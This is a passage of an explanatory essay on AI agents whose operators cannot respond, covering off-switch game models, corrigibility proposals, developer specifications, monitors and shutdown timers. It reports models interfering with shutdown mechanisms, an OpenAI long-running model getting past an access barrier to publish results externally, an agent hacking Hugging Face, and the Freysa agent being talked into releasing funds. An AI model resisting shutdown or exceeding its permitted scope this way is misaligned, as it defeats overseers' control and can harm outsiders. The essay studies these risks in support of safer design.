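Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down. Nakamitsu is right that a treaty remains possible, but the next step requires consensus, which was not reached in November.

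The CCW has limited autonomous behaviour before, when it set self-destruction times for mines in 1996. Countries that found those limits too weak negotiated the Ottawa Treaty outside the CCW in about a year. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch said after the conference that states can agree a treaty in 15 months. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons would avoid the Russian veto but would bind only the countries that joined, and the United States, Russia and Israel have stayed out of the Ottawa Treaty.

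## AI software agents whose operators cannot respond

An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out a task on a computer by itself. It may read files, run other programs, send messages or spend money. Its operator may be unable to respond because they are asleep, are supervising many other agents, or have left the company without telling anyone that the agent is still running. These causes are more common than distance or jamming, which seldom cut off contact. If the operator sleeps for eight hours, an agent that issues a command every three seconds will issue 9,600 in that time.

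### What differs from a vehicle

Pausing a software agent usually breaks nothing, and the agent can resume later where it stopped. Stopping and waiting is therefore a workable default for most office work, though it would crash an aeroplane. The exceptions are tasks that can cause harm if left half-finished. If the agent stops while moving customer records between two databases, half the records may end up in each. If it has sold one currency and not yet bought the other, its owner may lose money overnight. Such tasks have points of no return, but the agent, unlike a probe falling towards Jupiter, can usually choose when to reach them.

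AI agents receive less precise instructions than vehicles do. Cassini's controllers transmitted a burn sequence in numbers, whereas people give agents goals in ordinary language and leave much unsaid. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. An operator who could be reached could prevent this with one sentence. When the operator can't be reached, the agent has to guess, and its guesses become less reliable as circumstances differ more from what the operator had in mind.

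Fitness to act is also harder to measure in a software agent than in a drone. A drone with a weak motor climbs slowly, but a language model whose judgement is failing can still write fluent, confident reports. Self-tests may not help. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) discusses a scheme in which a machine follows a person's orders for a trial period while its software tries to predict them. If the predictions are accurate, the machine starts to decide for itself. If a fault makes the software treat two different actions as one, and the machine always performs the worse of the two, the software still predicts every order correctly and passes the test. The machine then keeps performing the worse action, and it never shuts down if shutting down was the better one.

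### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a machine has a reason to let people turn it off. In their model, a machine can take an action that is worth *U* to a person. The person knows *U*, but the machine has only an estimate. It has three options:

- Act at once, which is worth *U*.
- Propose the action and wait. The person either allows it, which is worth *U*, or switches the machine off, which is worth 0.
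- Switch itself off, which is worth 0.

The machine is designed to do what is best for the person. If the person always decides correctly, waiting has an expected value of

E[max(*U*, 0)]

Letting a person decide whether to stop the machine is worth at least as much as acting or switching off, whichever is better. It is worth strictly more if the machine's estimate leaves some chance that the action is good and some chance that it is bad. The advantage comes entirely from the person's information, because the person stops the machine only when the action would do harm.

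If something switched the machine off at random, like a lightning strike, the shutdown would reveal nothing about whether the planned action was good. Waiting would then never be better than the best of the other two options, acting immediately or switching itself off. An operator's silence is just as uninformative if the operator is asleep, so the agent should treat it as neither consent nor refusal.

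The value of asking also depends on who answers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any estimate of *U* and any pattern of human error, and shows that the machine's best choice depends on only five statistics.

A machine that is too uncertain is ineffective, according to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, although one that is too confident is difficult to correct. The more options the machine can choose from, the more value designers lose by making it readier to wait, which is discouraging for agents with access to a whole computer.

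### When nobody may answer

The original game assumes that the person responds. The following extension, an illustration with invented figures, drops that assumption. An action is worth +10 with a probability of 0.6 and −12 with a probability of 0.4. Acting without asking is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2

With perfect oversight, the person stops every bad action, which leaves 0.6 × 10 = 6. Let *r* be the chance that the person answers in time, and suppose that the agent goes ahead if no answer comes. Deferring is then worth

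6*r* + 1.2(1 − *r*) = 1.2 + 4.8*r*

so it gains 4.8*r* over acting alone. The formula *rqD*, for a machine that waits for contact to return, gives the same result. If waiting costs 1, deferring pays only when *r* exceeds 1/4.8, or about 0.21.

The table includes an agent that does nothing if it gets no answer. The values in the table's last two columns include the loss from waiting.

| Chance of an answer | Act at once | Ask, and act if nobody answers | Ask, and do nothing if nobody answers |
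|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 1.2 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 1.2 | 4.5 | 4.4 |

If an answer is likely, the rule for what the agent does when nobody answers hardly matters. The right rule also depends on the stakes. If a bad action lost 20 instead of 12, acting alone would be worth −2, so the agent should do nothing if nobody answered.

An answer can also be worthless. If the person decides wrongly with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, the gain from asking falls to *r*(4.8 − 10.8*e*). A tired supervisor who is wrong a quarter of the time is worth asking only if *r* exceeds 0.48. A supervisor who approves everything adds nothing, and OpenAI warns that asking users to confirm trivial actions can train them to approve every request automatically. An intruder who has taken over the operator's account and always answers wrongly reduces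 the value by 6*r*, so it would be better not to ask.

In the first row of the table, the operator is certainly dead, so *r* is zero and the calculation favours any action with a positive expected value. But the calculation may be wrong, and the agent may have no authority to take the action, since it gains no new powers when its operator dies.

### An agent with mistaken values

If the agent in the example puts the chance of harm at 4% instead of 40%, then by its own figures acting alone is worth 9.1, and asking gains at most 0.48, less than what it would lose by waiting. Because it underestimates the danger, the agent sees no reason to ask before acting, and it will never do so even if the operator is sitting at the screen.

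Carey worked through a stronger version of this objection. An agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. In one case out of ten, a programmer has reversed a sign, so the agent calculates +54 where the true value is −50. The faulty agent takes the risky action regardless of the person's orders. This loses 50 in 5% of all cases, which makes the expected result negative whatever strategy the person follows. Adding an off switch does not change this result if the agent may decide whether to obey it.

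The result improves if the person can force the shutdown, because they can then order the safe action and switch off any agent that disobeys. This strategy has an average value of 0.9. Carey therefore argues for a small shutdown module, a run-time monitor for software, that engineers can verify and that works even if the rest of the agent contains serious errors.

An override of this kind protects people only if the agent gains nothing by avoiding it. Carey first tried offering a large reward for shutting down, but this makes agents that are working properly shut down at once and do no work. He then tried giving the agent a reward equal to what it expected from continuing. This works if avoiding the switch slightly reduces the agent's reward, but fails if avoiding it slightly increases the reward. Carey did not solve the problem but thought a solution was feasible.

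These results favour a fixed, cautious default over a calculation by the agent. Under this default, an agent that gets no answer takes no irreversible step that its operator has not authorised. This wastes some time. In the example where the agent estimates a 4% chance of harm, a rule that it always ask loses 0.52 if the estimate is right and gains 3.8 if the true chance is 40%, assuming that somebody always answers. The rule is worth having if the agent mistakes a 40% chance for 4% in more than 12% of such cases. Designers seldom know that rate for a new kind of task, but they don't need to know it precisely when the possible damage is much larger than the loss from waiting.

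### Designs that accept shutdown

Researchers call an agent *corrigible* if it accepts correction. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes the usual definition, from a 2015 paper by Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong, of a system that "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention". Carey summarises the four conditions that Soares and his co-authors set:

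- The agent has an incentive to shut down if somebody presses its shutdown button.
- It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
- It has no incentive to press the button itself.
- It has an incentive to create other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.

Meeting all four conditions is difficult. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the approach in the 2015 paper could at best make a machine indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. The third condition matters because an agent that seeks its own shutdown is fairly safe but not very useful, as *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) points out.

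The four conditions do not cover the case where nobody is left to press the shutdown button, so an agent that met them all could keep working for years after its operators had died. Designers can handle this case with a command-loss timer that triggers shutdown unless the operator resets the timer before it runs out. The agent should then have no incentive to delay the timer or make it run out early.

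The philosopher Elliott Thornley has studied why shutdown is hard to build in. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out six assumptions that he made in 2024. Four concern the agent's preferences:

- They do not depend on which other options are available.
- They are transitive, so an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- The agent prefers higher chances of better results.
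- If it is indifferent between two results, it does not care how probability is divided between them.

The agent also plans backwards from the last step, and it cares about tampering with its shutdown button only because of the results. Under these assumptions, its overall preference between the results determines what it does about the button. Most goals are easier for an agent to achieve if it stays switched on, so many such agents would favour preventing shutdown.

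Thornley's proposed remedy is an agent that has preferences only between courses of action that last equally long. Such an agent would rather write eight summaries in an hour than five, but it has no preference between eight summaries in one hour and fifty in ten hours. It therefore has no reason to spend effort delaying its shutdown. Thornley and colleagues have trained simple simulated agents to behave roughly like this in small grid worlds. That shows the idea can work in principle, but an agent on a company's computer network has far more ways to affect its shutdown, including by accident.

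In 2024 Max Harms, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed making corrigibility the agent's only goal. His agent would treat itself as a possibly flawed tool and try to keep its operator able to understand and correct it. It would do other work only because the operator wanted it done.

The three proposals deal mainly with operators who can still act. The table shows what each seems to imply when the operator is dead or permanently out of reach.

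| Proposal | Likely behaviour without a living operator | What designers would need to add |
|---|---|---|
| Soares and co-authors | Continues the original task | A timer that presses the button |
| Thornley | Continues, with no reason to interfere with a timer | The timer, and limits on the work done before it runs out |
| Harms | Has nobody left to serve, so it may wait or try to restore contact | A named successor, and limits on those attempts |

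Harms's proposal, an agent whose only goal is to be correctable, comes closest to a safe default because the agent has no separate mission to pursue after its principal dies. But that goal gives the agent a strong reason to find out whether anybody can still correct it. Emailing a few colleagues would be harmless, but the agent might also do harm by breaking into the building's cameras to look for survivors.

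Existing language models do not reliably meet even the simplest condition. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish reported in 2026 that several leading models sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task, even when told to allow the shutdown. The rate varied widely with the wording of the instructions, and developers have since released newer models, so the reported rates are a poor guide to any particular system today. *ShutdownMod* (2026) proposes a way to turn any recorded run of an agent into a shutdown test, which could show whether a model behaves differently in the middle of real work. Until models consistently pass such tests, the timer should run on a computer that the agent cannot control.

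### What developers tell their agents to do

Anthropic's constitution, released in January 2026, describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, and relies heavily on the model's judgement. It says the model should take special care with actions that could destroy something, and that pausing for a person's confirmation is usually most worthwhile just before such an action. But on long tasks, the model should also avoid waiting idly. It should look for a way to put its question to someone, make its choices clear and reversible, and continue other work in the meantime. If nobody seems to know that a process is still running, the model may bring the work to an orderly close.

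The constitution also covers compromised oversight, such as when somebody has stolen the model. If Claude has strong evidence of this, it should stop helping and become "safely passive and non-participatory". Even then, it should not deceive people, sabotage their work, copy itself elsewhere or resist shutdown. In the extended game, this is the right response to an intruder whose answers are worse than none. An operator's silence alone would not be strong evidence, because the operator is far more likely to be asleep than the model is to have been stolen.

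OpenAI's rules are closer to a written permit. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) date them to September 2025, shortly after the company released an agent that could act on websites. Under the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, the user and the model must share an understanding of the model's scope, meaning which sub-goals it may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must pause. Every scope needs a *shutdown timer*, after which the model "ceases actions until a new scope is confirmed". The Spec suggests recording the permitted tools, the deadline and the maximum cost in a form that a computer can check. If the model passes work to other agents, they must keep to the same scope and obey an order to stop.

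In one of OpenAI's examples, a model books a trip to London with a budget of $4,000 and 24 hours to complete the reservations. Suppose the user then boards a long flight, and the last suitable hotel would bring the total to $4,100. The model must not book it, because it may not go beyond its scope even when that seems to be in the user's interest. The user loses a convenient hotel room, but without this rule every agent could extend its own authority whenever it estimated that the user would approve.

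For irreversible actions within scope, OpenAI recommends making backups, running a trial and recording how to undo the work, in case somebody shuts the model down halfway. An agent should not start a 40-minute database change with 20 minutes left on its timer.

| Situation | Anthropic's constitution, January 2026 | OpenAI's Model Spec, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Before a destructive step | Pausing is most likely to be worthwhile here | Prefer reversible methods, and pause where the scope requires it |
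| The user does not reply | Continue with reversible work; close down if the process seems forgotten | Continue within the scope until the timer runs out |
| Instructions from a doubtful source | Check important approvals against other information | Ask the user to confirm before any costly action |
| Shutdown | Do not resist | Do not pursue self-preservation or evade shutdown |

If the operator is dead, OpenAI's 2025 rules give the clearer answer. When the timer runs out and nobody confirms a new scope, the agent remains stopped until somebody else with authority over it takes charge. It may not adopt a mission of its own in the meantime. The Spec even forbids it to act directly for OpenAI's stated purpose of benefiting humanity unless somebody instructs it to. Anthropic's approach handles situations that a timer does not cover, such as when an agent notices on the second day of a two-week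 scope that the project has been cancelled. Its weakness is that the model has to judge its own situation, and that judgment is doubtful when the model's fitness is in question.

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the new version adds explicit guidance on supporting human oversight and correction. The new version also changes control of side effects from a root principle, which no user or developer could override, to a user-level principle. OpenAI's release note, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), mentions the revised guidance on side effects but not the shutdown timer.

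thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a blog post comparing the versions, regrets the change to side effects, but cites an assessment by one of Anthropic's models that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already permit. That is probably true while the user is watching. It is less certain for an unattended agent, because a user who waives the principle at noon can't reconsider at midnight, and the side effects may fall on other people.

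These documents describe how models are meant to behave, and OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not fully reflect the new Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. An operator who needs an agent to stop at six o'clock should therefore set its passwords to expire at six, as well as instructing it to stop.

### OpenAI's long-running model

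OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that a model trained to work on one problem for a very long time sometimes acted outside its instructions when some OpenAI staff were given access to it. In one test, it published results on a public website although its users had told it to report them only inside the company. It had followed conflicting instructions in the task documents and got past a barrier meant to prevent outside access. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. OpenAI found that steps that each looked acceptable could together lead to a result nobody would have approved.

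Earlier models had usually stopped at such barriers and returned to the user. This was an unintended safeguard, and training the model to persist weakened it. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. Even an agent with only a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking a rule at each step has a 62% chance of breaking it at least once in a night of 9,600 steps.

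OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from the incidents. It trained the model to remember instructions for longer and gave users a better view of what it was doing. It also added a monitor that follows the whole course of the work instead of judging each action separately. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. This suits an absent operator well, because the monitor can pause the session without waiting for an answer.

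The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions when OpenAI repeated a small number of the earlier tasks. The company judged all the actions they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. These results are encouraging but limited because the tasks were few, the model did not always attempt the same actions again, and OpenAI assessed its own product. According to CNA, OpenAI also disclosed that one of its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. An agent that leaves its permitted area can therefore harm people who never agreed to the experiment.

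The first version of the monitor was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since adjusted it to interrupt less often. For most office work, a cautious setting does little harm. If the monitor wrongly pauses 5% of overnight sessions, halfway through on average, and nobody restarts them until morning, the operator loses 2.5% of the night's work.

### Programs that nobody can halt

Some programs have no pause function. A *blockchain* is a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly, so that no single owner can change it. A *smart contract* is a program, stored on a blockchain, that can hold money and pay it out under fixed rules. Unless its authors include a way to stop or change it, it remains available for as long as the network exists, even after they die.

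In June 2016 an attacker exploited an error in The DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract. The attacker moved about 3.6 million ether, a digital currency, worth more than $50 million at the time. The fund's creators could see the withdrawals but could not stop the program. The contract's rules happened to prevent the attacker from spending the money for about four weeks, during which most of the people who ran the network agreed to change its records and return the funds. A minority refused and continued with the original records. The delay allowed time to return the investors' money, but thousands of people had to agree to the remedy, which a smaller failure would not have justified.

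Adding a way to stop a contract creates its own danger. In November 2017 a user gained control of a program that hundreds of digital wallets from the company Parity depended on and, apparently by accident, used its stop function to destroy it. The function was unprotected and its effect could not be undone, so more than 500,000 ether became permanently inaccessible.

The developers of Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of payments, gave up their power to change its main smart contracts in 2020. The American government imposed sanctions on the service in 2022, partly because North Korean hackers had used it, but the contracts kept running. In 2024 an appeals court ruled that the sanctions law did not cover the unchangeable contracts because no one could own or control them, so they were not property. The government lifted the sanctions in 2025. Even a state may be unable to stop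 such a program, although it can prosecute people who write or use it.

Adding an AI model gives such a program much wider discretion. The model is too large to run on most blockchains, so it normally runs on an ordinary server and sends instructions to a contract that holds its money. Whoever controls the server can switch it off, and a company that supplies the model can cut off access, so for now the AI is usually easier to stop than the contract. Some developers try to limit this control by putting the agent and its secret key inside sealed hardware, so that even the machine's owner can't take the money or change the agent's instructions. The owner can still stop the agent by unplugging the machine, unless the agent has paid strangers to run copies of it.

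A public game in November 2024 showed the risk of letting an AI agent make irreversible payments based on goals written in ordinary language. The agent, Freysa, controlled a prize fund and had instructions never to release it. Players paid to send it messages, and after 481 failures, one message persuaded it to transfer about $47,000. If one attempt in 482 succeeds and nobody can halt the agent, a patient attacker will eventually win. The players had agreed to this risk, but people who entrust their savings to such an agent may not understand it.

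Developers can limit the damage by writing restrictions into the contract, where the agent cannot change them. A contract could cap daily payments, delay large ones for a week and end the agent's authority unless several named people renew it. It could also give someone a key that can only pause payments.

### The cost of stopping needlessly

Software can also do harm by stopping. In July 2024 a faulty update to a security program crashed about 8.5 million computers, and hospitals had to postpone operations. If many hospitals used AI agents that stopped whenever a supervisor failed to answer, one failure in a shared messaging service could have a similar effect.

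An agent might read laboratory results overnight and alert a doctor if a patient is getting worse. If the staff would miss one dangerous result every 50 nights without it, and its permission lapses on one night in 20 because nobody renews it, the lapses will cause the hospital to miss one dangerous result every 1,000 nights. Continuing to send alerts risks little more than waking a doctor unnecessarily. If the agent can also change drug doses, continuing to do so without supervision is much more dangerous. The hospital should therefore let the permission to change doses expire, but not the permission to send alerts.

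Some medical devices already work on this principle. Automated insulin pumps adjust the dose using readings from a glucose sensor. If the readings stop, the pumps commonly return to a fixed rate chosen in advance, because either cutting off the insulin or continuing to adjust the dose without data could be fatal.

Infrastructure allows a similar fallback, but only for a limited time. An agent that manages a town's water pumps could keep to the last approved schedule when its operators do not respond, without trying new settings. If the tanks would run dry after nine hours on that schedule, the water company needs somebody who can reach the pumps within that time, and the agent should start calling people well before the nine hours are up.

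In an emergency, waiting for an answer can do more harm than any answer could offset. Under the illustrative figures, asking gains at most 4.8, so it is never worthwhile when waiting loses 5, even if the operator is certain to reply. An agent that made this calculation for a bleeding patient would act alone, even if its figures were wrong. Hospitals have long handled the same problem among their staff with *standing orders*, which let a nurse give certain drugs in defined emergencies without first calling a doctor. Doctors write these orders in advance and state the symptoms, the drug and the maximum dose. An agent could work under the same kind of order, provided a separate program checks the dose before the pump delivers it.
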